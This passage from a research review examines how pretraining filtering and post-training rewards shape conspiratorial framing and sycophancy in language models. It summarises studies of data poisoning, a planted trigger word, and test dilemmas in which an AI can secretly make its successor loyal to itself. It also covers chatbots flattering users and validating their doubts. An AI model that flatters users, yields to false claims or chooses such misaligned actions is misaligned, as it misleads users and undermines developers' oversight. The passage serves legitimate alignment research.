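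The influential examples included computer code, mathematical formatting and meaningless strings of repeated letters. The components still developed when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the examples during the critical period, and the models with altered data eventually reached similar levels. The most influential examples mainly affected how quickly the model learned the skill. They also looked for the sources of a few sparse autoencoder features, such as one for mathematical notation, but didn't test those sources by retraining.

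If a model learns a suspicious tone in the same way, removing the documents that contribute most would only delay that learning. But suspicion occurs in much less text than repetition, which is in almost all of it, so the tone could depend more heavily on particular documents.

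## Filtering or adding pretraining text and retraining

The most direct way to find out how a set of documents affected a model is to retrain the model without them. Influence scores and feature rankings can help researchers choose which documents to remove, but only retraining measures the effect of removing them. Researchers have run such experiments on text about AI misbehaviour, hazardous biology, medicine and toxic speech. No one seems to have published one on conspiratorial text, so the evidence comes from experiments on related behaviour.

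### What a fair comparison needs

If a developer deletes a tenth of the data and trains a new model on the rest, that model also gets less training than the original. Researchers therefore replace the deleted text so that both models train on the same number of tokens. But replacing conspiracy forums with encyclopedia articles would also remove slang, arguments and first-person writing, and losing any of these could change the model's tone.

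Both models also need the same post-training, and researchers need to test them before and after it. Testing before post-training shows what the models learned in pretraining, and testing again afterward shows whether a user would notice any difference between them.

Each version of the pretraining data needs several training runs, because even models trained on identical data differ slightly. Suppose the share of conspiratorial answers varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (an invented figure). If the filter has no effect, a comparison of one filtered model with one unfiltered model will still show a gap of more than 4 points about a third of the time. With five models of each kind, the gap between the averages would be that large less than 4% of the time.

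Few experiments meet all these conditions, mainly because of the cost.

### Text about AI misbehaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI systems. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so they trained only one per condition.

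The misalignment test has 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma for an AI and offering two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the misaligned action, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The main comparison involved four versions of the training data:

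- The unfiltered version had the usual amount of text about AI.
- The filtered version left out any document that a keyword list flagged, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data. Other documents from the same collection filled the gap.
- The misalignment version added synthetic documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action, amounting to about 1% of the tokens.
- The alignment version added a similar amount about AIs that chose the aligned action.

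The added documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. They covered the dilemmas in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the models learned anything beyond the specific dilemmas.

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation, adapted from Olmo 3's. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The assistants' instructions were "You are an AI assistant."

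| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions | Assistant, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misalignment added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Alignment added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
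| Filtered, with alignment added throughout | 4% | 4% | 11% | 9% |

Much of the gap between the unfiltered and alignment versions remained after post-training. On the article questions, it shrank from 36 points to between 22 and 29, depending on the assistant's instructions. The benefit of filtering was less durable, falling from 14 points to between 4 and 10.

The improvement from filtering may not come from removing stories of misbehaviour in particular, because the keyword list removed nearly all discussion of AI, including neutral technical writing. The unfiltered model also tended more than the others to pick an answer by its position in the list. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so this tendency would pull the unfiltered model's score toward 50% and could account for some of the gap between it and the filtered models.

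Surprisingly, adding misalignment text throughout training produced a less misaligned assistant than training on unfiltered data did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. Each condition was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Why good examples did more than filtering

Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added alignment documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no text about AIs in such situations. Filtering removed bad examples but added nothing for the model to imitate.

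The added documents also resembled the test. For each article question, about 2,800 documents described an AI making the aligned choice in a similar situation. This resemblance may not explain the whole effect, since misalignment also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, but those questions still concerned the same general risks, such as deception and seeking power.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested less closely matched examples by adding nearly 900 million tokens of out-of-copyright fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. This worked far less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or because small models can't apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes decisions.

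That result is a mild reason to doubt that training on thrillers could lead a chatbot to treat real events as cover-ups. However, the test measured which action a model chose, and training on fiction may affect a model's tone much more than its choice of actions.

Once the good examples were in the data, filtering made little difference to the final assistants. It lowered the base model's misalignment on article questions from 9% to 4%, but the assistants trained from the two base models ended up at 12% and 11%. All four main versions, including those trained on the good examples, developed emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

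### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better at keeping a model from learning facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their models were the same size as those in *Alignment Pretraining* and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers' strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. A milder version sent the final-stage documents with such terms to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. They replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

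The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, and no better than guessing when the questions didn't list possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Those safeguards failed quickly even under fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles.

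But when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models trained on filtered data still answered well. Filtering therefore wouldn't stop a chatbot from repeating a conspiracy theory it found in a web search.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Two studies of toxic and unsafe text found that removing it can backfire. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus text from the forum 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, with two models at each level.

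They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. An automated rater scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts about demographic groups on a scale from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
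| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction left it less toxic than the model trained without 4chan text. The difference was large for steering and preference optimisation and small for fine-tuning. Steered models became more toxic again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the data, but they stayed less toxic than the model trained without it.

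Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the data, weakening its direction also disturbs the concepts that share it. More toxic text gives toxicity a clearer direction of its own. In support, they found that a simple classifier could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan.

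The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers added 4chan text without removing anything, so those models also had more training overall. A fairer control would have added the same amount of text from a politer forum. Second, the strong steering that produced the most striking result, a score of 2.6, also raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with a rise from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model.

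The 4chan posts came from the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, where the QAnon conspiracy theory began. The models were therefore probably trained on a good deal of conspiratorial text, but Li and colleagues measured only toxicity. Scoring the same models for conspiratorial framing would be an easy first test.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, took a broader approach. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then received safety training, which reduced their compliance with harmful requests to almost zero. To see how well this held up, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again:

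- The model trained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests.
- The model trained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%.
- Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages, with explanations of what was wrong with them, reduced compliance to 33.6%.
- Adding examples of refusals as well reduced it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons reduced it to 20.0%.

The researchers suggest that the model trained only on safe pages had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. But the filter also removed much ordinary writing about public life, because a page could score 2 for briefly mentioning political or religious beliefs.

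The scoring instructions put conspiracy theories at level 4, alongside extremist beliefs and detailed references to illegal activities. Maini and colleagues therefore filtered out at least some conspiratorial text, but report no separate results for it.

### Why facts and attitudes may differ

O'Brien and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings with their own. A specific scientific fact appears in a small number of documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. A tendency such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up almost anywhere. They therefore suspect that filtering can durably remove facts but not tendencies, and that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

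They describe this as speculation, though they did find that filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. Later results from *Alignment Pretraining* suggest the difference is one of degree. Choosing to deceive a developer is a tendency, and filtering reduced it by 14 points in the base model. This may have worked because the tendency concerned a single subject, AI, and a keyword list could find text about it. A general habit of suspicion could come from text on any subject.

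### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents removes a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and aimed to limit the models' medical knowledge while preserving their knowledge of biology.

To find medical tokens, researchers in one study picked about 600 medical features from an existing sparse autoencoder and used them to label examples to train a small classifier. During pretraining, they either ignored the model's predictions of medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

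For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering. Its effect also grew with model size. When the blank marker replaced filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Filtering did not always make the model harder to control. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with blank markers refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

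This seems to contradict the studies of toxic text, but Rathi and Radford argue that refusing medical questions is an easier task, because a model only has to notice words it hasn't learned. Toxic speech mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model can't recognise it that way. The filtered models could recognise medicine as unfamiliar, but in a further test they did worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease.

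Conspiratorial framing is more like toxic speech in this respect. For example, "Ask yourself why the test results came out on a Friday night" contains no specialist vocabulary for a filter to remove. A model trained without any text about conspiracy theories might likewise recognise the subject as unfamiliar but be unable to tell a conspiracy theory from its rebuttal. Token filtering could also spoil a fact-check by deleting the false claim but leaving its rebuttal.

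### Small doses and false text

The timing of added text can matter more than its quantity. When Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of misalignment documents throughout training, the base model's misalignment rose by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Adding only 500 million tokens during the last 1% of training raised it by about 28 points on both. The late addition also left the assistant more misaligned than the unfiltered assistant, by 7 points on the article questions and 4 on the textbook ones.

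Waight and colleagues also added the propaganda articles at the end of pretraining, so their experiment may overstate the effect of text scattered throughout a crawl. But what a model learns early may last longer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites studies in which early exposure to data made models more resistant to later fine-tuning.

False text doesn't always teach a model false beliefs. O'Brien and colleagues added inaccurate biology documents to the final stage of training, hoping to make models trained on filtered data even less knowledgeable, but the models' test scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that documents written one at a time didn't form a coherent false account. Conspiracy websites tend to repeat the same account, so they may be more effective at teaching false beliefs.

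In 2025, Alexandra Souly and others reported that poisoning a model, which means planting text to change its behaviour, takes a nearly constant number of documents regardless of the dataset's size. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text could also shift a model's general tendencies. If it could, a conspiracy theory might influence a model even if it made up a tiny share of a crawl.

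### Conspiracy theories as claims and as style

A conspiracy theory combines a set of claims with a way of talking, and filtering would probably affect the two differently. Deleting the four documents that mention the invented Inspector Varnham would almost certainly prevent a model from naming her. But the claim that the CIA killed Kennedy also appears in histories, news reports and fact-checks. If a filter removed only the pages promoting it, the model would still learn about the claim, mostly from sources that dispute it.

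A conspiratorial style would be harder to remove than specific theories, because a chatbot could also learn it from thrillers and political columns. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about attitudes, deleting conspiracy websites would make a chatbot less likely to assert specific theories but would change its tone much less.

A more thorough filter would also remove fact-checks and histories of conspiracy theories. The model might then fail to recognise a conspiracy theory when a user brings one up or a search finds one. For example, it would not have learned the evidence against chemtrails and might accept a well-written page promoting the theory. This risk may be smaller if the model can still learn to debunk claims in general from other subjects, which may be how chatbots countered the new theory about Hurricane Milton.

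### The missing experiment

An experiment on conspiratorial text would need at least six versions of the same pretraining data:

| Version | Change to the data | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | How often does conspiratorial language normally appear? |
| No promotion | Remove text that promotes conspiracy theories | Did these sources teach the language? |
| No conspiracy topics | Also remove fact-checks, news and histories about the theories | Does the model need this knowledge to rebut them? |
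| No cover-up fiction | Remove thrillers and similar stories | Did storytelling teach the language? |
| Control | Remove ordinary forum posts and opinion pieces, as many tokens as in "no promotion" | Does losing any argumentative text have the same effect? |
| Extra promotion | Raise promotional text to 1% of the tokens | Does a larger dose have a larger effect? |

Replacement text should be in the same genre as the text it replaces, such as forum posts or novels. There is probably far more cover-up fiction than conspiracy writing, so the researchers should report the effect per million tokens removed as well as the total effect.

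Filtering by website would miss copies on other sites, so the filter should classify individual documents. LOCO, the collection that supplied most of Bates and colleagues' articles, ranks texts by how conspiratorial they are and could provide examples for the classifier, alongside fact-checks, court records and thrillers. Researchers should also estimate how much conspiratorial text the filter missed, because the remaining text would make these sources look less important than they are.

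Each model would then go through post-training twice, once with a reward for agreeing with the user and once without. The results would replace the invented figures in the opening section's two-by-two table.

The researchers should test each base model and both assistants on four kinds of question:

- Questions about well-known theories show whether the model asserts them.
- Questions about invented events, such as the poisoned reservoir, show whether it uses conspiratorial framing when it can't have learned any claims about them.
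- Conversations with a suspicious user show whether it endorses the suspicion.
- Requests to identify or rebut a conspiracy theory show whether filtering has damaged that ability.

Researchers could label the framing using Bates and colleagues' six traits, plus a label for endorsement. Human raters should check a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Repeating the tests after some unrelated fine-tuning would also be worthwhile, because safety training made the assistants in *Safety Pretraining* look alike until they were fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

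The cost is manageable at a small scale. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 processors, which would cost about $340 at the hourly price in *Alignment Pretraining*. Training each of the six versions five times would cost about $10,000 before post-training. Models this small may be too weak to hold a convincing conversation, so researchers would need to retrain the most informative versions at a larger size. Training all six versions three times at 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $630,000.

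If removing promotional text reduced conspiratorial answers about both Kennedy and the invented reservoir, and the control did not, that would be strong evidence that the model learned both the claims and the style from identifiable sources. If only the answers about Kennedy changed, the style must have come from somewhere else, and the version without cover-up fiction should be examined next. If the base models differed but the assistants didn't, developers would have little reason to filter. If removing all mention of conspiracy theories left the model unable to rebut them, adding good rebuttals to the data would probably work better than deleting anything.

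## How post-training can select conspiratorial language

Post-training that favours answers agreeing with suspicious users could produce a conspiratorial chatbot even if the developer had deleted every conspiracy website from the pretraining data. Most of the evidence for this concerns sycophancy, but one experiment measured the promotion of conspiracy theories directly.

### From a user's suspicion to a conspiratorial answer

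Suppose a user writes that the council has closed the reservoir without giving a reason, and that something feels wrong. The model could answer in several ways, each with some probability. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

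new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The constant β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. The table shows what happens when β is 1 and the reward measures only how agreeable an answer is. (The answers and figures are invented.)

| Answer | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reservoirs often close for maintenance. The council should have a notice." | 70% | 0 | 40% |
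| "That must be frustrating. You deserve an explanation." | 25% | 1 | 39% |
| "You're right to be suspicious. Ask who benefits from the silence." | 5% | 2 | 21% |

The conspiratorial answer is now four times as common, although the reward has nothing to do with conspiracy theories. The developer also didn't have to supply a conspiratorial example, because in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, and it had already learned the style in pretraining.

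The example assumes that people rate suspicious answers highly, and the persuasion experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that they might. Participants found the model more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than against one, and they reported more trust in AI afterward. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, but doing so would probably have rewarded conspiratorial answers.

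Training a model to agree with users may also make its tone more suspicious. In OpenAI's steering experiments, the "provocative" feature increased unwarranted validation and produced incendiary language, so training that strengthened this feature to increase agreement could also make the model sound angrier.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report the most direct test in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten answers.

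One test had 125 questions that measured whether a model would promote conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. The warm models' error rate on it was 5.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warm models also made more errors on general knowledge and medical questions. When users stated a false belief, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

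As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Both versions contained any conspiratorial content that was in the conversations, so that content can't explain why the warm models did worse than the cold ones. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general loss of safeguards is an unlikely cause. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may have differed in more than warmth.

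They had predicted this result because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns this association in pretraining could become less likely to correct users when fine-tuning makes it warmer. If that's right, pretraining contributed to the conspiratorial answers through ordinary friendly writing rather than conspiracy websites.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

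Something similar seems to have happened in a commercial chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Validating doubts is close to endorsing a suspicion, although the company doesn't mention conspiracy theories.

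The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer gets 2 points from the main reward and 0 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0 and 3. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores 1.6 and the flattering one 0.6. If each counts for half, the honest answer scores 1 and the flattering one 1.5.

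OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company changed the chatbot's instructions late on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update almost certainly caused the problem, but it is less clear which part was responsible, because the update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the new reward.

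### How a rewarded habit spreads

The reward for the "Nerdy" personality seems to have caused ChatGPT's "goblin" habit, and the habit outlasted the reward. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more common, and some of the model's answers were then used for fine-tuning, which made the words more common still. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it used the words even more than its predecessor did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of them, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

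The habit began with a reward used to train an earlier model, but a researcher who searched only GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would have found these examples and might have looked no further. If a reward for engaging answers made "they don't want you to know" more common in one chatbot, the phrase could likewise reach the next one through its fine-tuning data.

### Sycophancy from ordinary preference data

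Post-training can produce sycophancy even when nobody rewards agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly. Each answer was challenged with a message such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer about 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning left the rate almost unchanged.

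The preference data had about 260,000 pairs of answers. For 125,000 of them, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

Blank and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model on different versions of this data. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer. The last column comes from a supplementary test in which the user proposed a specific wrong answer.

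| Training after the first fine-tuning | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| All the preference data | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Only pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| Only Qwen pairs | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| Qwen pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |

Swapping the preferred and rejected Qwen answers almost eliminated the behaviour when the user only objected. But the swap trained the model to imitate the weaker answers, so it isn't a practical remedy. The model's accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it wrote long answers that the test cut off.

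The preferred answers did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones did, so agreement does not explain how post-training could select conspiratorial language. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers did what the user asked. A model that rated all the pairs found agreement in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, so if anything, the labels discouraged agreement with false claims.

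Blank and colleagues looked instead at the models that had written the answers. When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

reward = ln(probability under the preferred model ÷ probability under the rejected model)

Training therefore rewards anything more typical of the preferred model, including habits that are hard to see in any single answer. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. Learning to write more like Qwen3-32B and less like Qwen3-0.6B seems to have made Olmo more compliant as well.

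To test this, the researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers had at least as large an effect as the original one, while fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect.

The ratio can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% versus 6.7%), but using the 14B model for the preferred answers and the 4B model for the rejected ones still raised Olmo's rate to 24.5%. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar sycophancy rates to write the answers, but that evidently doesn't always prevent an increase.

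Preference optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3, an assistant that Ai2 built from a Llama base model, the sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7% at this stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

The last column of the table may matter most for conspiracy theories, because a suspicious user often has a culprit in mind. The fine-tuned Olmo model almost always gave in when the user named a wrong answer, so preference optimisation could not raise that rate much. The study is good evidence that neutral-looking data can make a model yield to a vague objection, but weaker evidence that it would make a model accept a specific accusation. It tested only factual multiple-choice questions and trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

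### A cause that belongs to no single example

Olmo's sycophancy doesn't seem to come from just a few pairs of answers. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by comparing how preference optimisation changed the model's internal activity with how that activity differs between the pair's two answers. Removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs barely reduced the sycophancy. In an earlier study of another unwanted behaviour, removing the top 30,000 had eliminated 63% of it.

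They also used a different method to select the 25,000 Qwen pairs that looked most likely to cause sycophancy. Training on these pairs raised the sycophancy rate by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs, and the selection made no difference with Olmo's usual training settings. Training on 75,000 random Qwen pairs was enough to produce as much sycophancy as training on the full dataset.

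A coin that lands heads 51% of the time has the same property. In 100,000 tosses it will give about 51,000 heads, but no single toss reveals the bias. Using another coin would help, but deleting tosses at random would not. If someone deletes 60,000, the other 40,000 will still include about 20,400 heads, four standard deviations more than a fair coin would give.

The choice of models to write the answers has a large counterfactual effect, as swapping the labels showed, while any one pair of answers has almost none. A suspicious tone could have the same kind of cause. The accurate explanation would then be something like "the developer used this model to write the preferred answers", which a ranked list of documents would not reveal.

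### Tracing behaviour to rewarded answers

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because the training examples are answers that the model writes during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for whether influence methods can identify the answers responsible for a behaviour.

Nautiyal, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A short round of fine-tuning taught the model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about half the answers could get a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should therefore pick out the answers that got the bonus, so its results could be checked.

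The table shows the share of each method's selected answers that were correct, in three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The targeted methods selected answers whose gradients resembled the gradient for producing "QZXBT". The control ranked answers by gradient size alone.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
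| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The control's success makes the targeted methods' results less impressive. The control succeeded because of the training algorithm, which has the model write four answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If all four get the same reward, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus created differences in reward, and so larger gradients. Both kinds of method had mostly found the steps at which the model learned something. Among those steps, neither did better than chance at finding the answers with the bonus.

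This was partly unavoidable, because the test recorded only one gradient per step. Nautiyal therefore generated new answers from a saved copy of each model and measured their gradients separately. After correcting for how predictable each answer was, the targeted method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where 50% is chance. The second model's 62% fell to 53% on a fresh set of answers. A researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the method did better than chance or that it did not.

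The rewarded answers affected the behaviour. In an earlier, similar experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other answers did not change its frequency.

These results come from one very small model and one artificial behaviour, so they don't show that attribution fails in larger models. They are still a reason to distrust any result that lacks repeated runs or a control for gradient size. More promisingly, the gradient for the word "QZXBT" itself pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. Looking at a single word's gradient might help with stock phrases, but a suspicious tone has no single word to examine.

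### Before and after post-training

If post-training selects conspiratorial language, that language should be more common in the assistant's output than in the base model's. No one seems to have published a comparison of conspiratorial output at each stage of training. Two studies have compared sycophancy at each stage, and their results partly conflict.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. It measured how strongly each model preferred its own answer and how much of that preference a user's claim removed. The initial preference matters because a model that rarely changes its answer may just have been more confident to begin with.

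Every base model shifted its answer toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to the model's answer without proposing another, base models largely kept it, while every post-trained model gave it up more often than its base model did. When the objection did name an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance rather than a response to evidence.

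In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models. They gave each one a short moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark.

In most models, both kinds of yielding appeared before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion at first made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon its verdict than a neutral remark did. This gap rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers added examples of instructions. In Apertus, the gap changed little until fine-tuning, when it grew from 10 to 27 points. Between the base model and the finished assistant, the gap typically changed by 11 points, rising in some models and falling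 in others.

The results may differ because Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had chosen, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts they had supplied themselves, which a base model may be less likely to keep. Both groups found that base models already defer to an opinion the user has stated. A chatbot is in the same situation when its user already believes in a conspiracy, so this tendency probably exists before post-training. It doesn't necessarily come from web text, since its largest rise in Olmo 3 followed the addition of instruction examples.

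Post-training had a clearer effect on which stories a model abandoned its verdict on. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama assistant come from the same base model. When the user disagreed about the peanuts, the probability of abandoning the verdict rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. Across all the stories, the base model's pattern of yielding usually predicted little of the assistant's, while that of the version saved after preference optimisation predicted most of it. If this also holds for conspiracy theories, a chatbot could inherit a general willingness to agree and learn in post-training which theories to resist. That would fit the uneven answers about Kennedy and chemtrails.

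Finished models differ greatly too. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared how often models confirmed the beliefs of simulated users who were only distressed and users who were also delusional. Olmo 3's average score for confirming delusions rose from 0.12 with the first group to 1.08 with the second, while the scores of commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, rose by 0.06 or less. These models differ in size and pretraining as well as post-training, so we can't attribute the gap to any one stage. Running the same test on each published stage of Olmo 3 would be an easy way to narrow down the cause.

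### What rewards can't create

Post-training also suppresses conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 usually argued against them even when instructed to argue for them, and there is no evidence that its pretraining data lacked them. A reward for accuracy can work through the same formula as a reward for agreement, by making "Reservoirs often close for maintenance" more probable.

Under the formula, if an answer's old probability is zero, its new probability is also zero, whatever the reward. A model that had never read about Inspector Varnham would have almost no chance of naming her, so a reward for agreement couldn't teach it to accuse her.

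The models that researchers have tested readily adopt a conspiratorial tone. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* reports that targeted prompts easily made models agree with conspiratorial statements without triggering their safeguards. Training had at most discouraged this tendency, and a reward that favoured agreement could bring it back.

### Misleading a user with true statements

A strict reward for accuracy might not prevent the worst effects of sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to show why. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of a sycophantic chatbot from that of an excitable user in chat logs, but they can in a simulation, where they control both.

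The simulated user is trying to decide between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The model makes these assumptions:

- One possibility is true, and the user starts out thinking that each is equally likely.
- In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to their current belief.
- The chatbot then finds two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
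- An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it.
- The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

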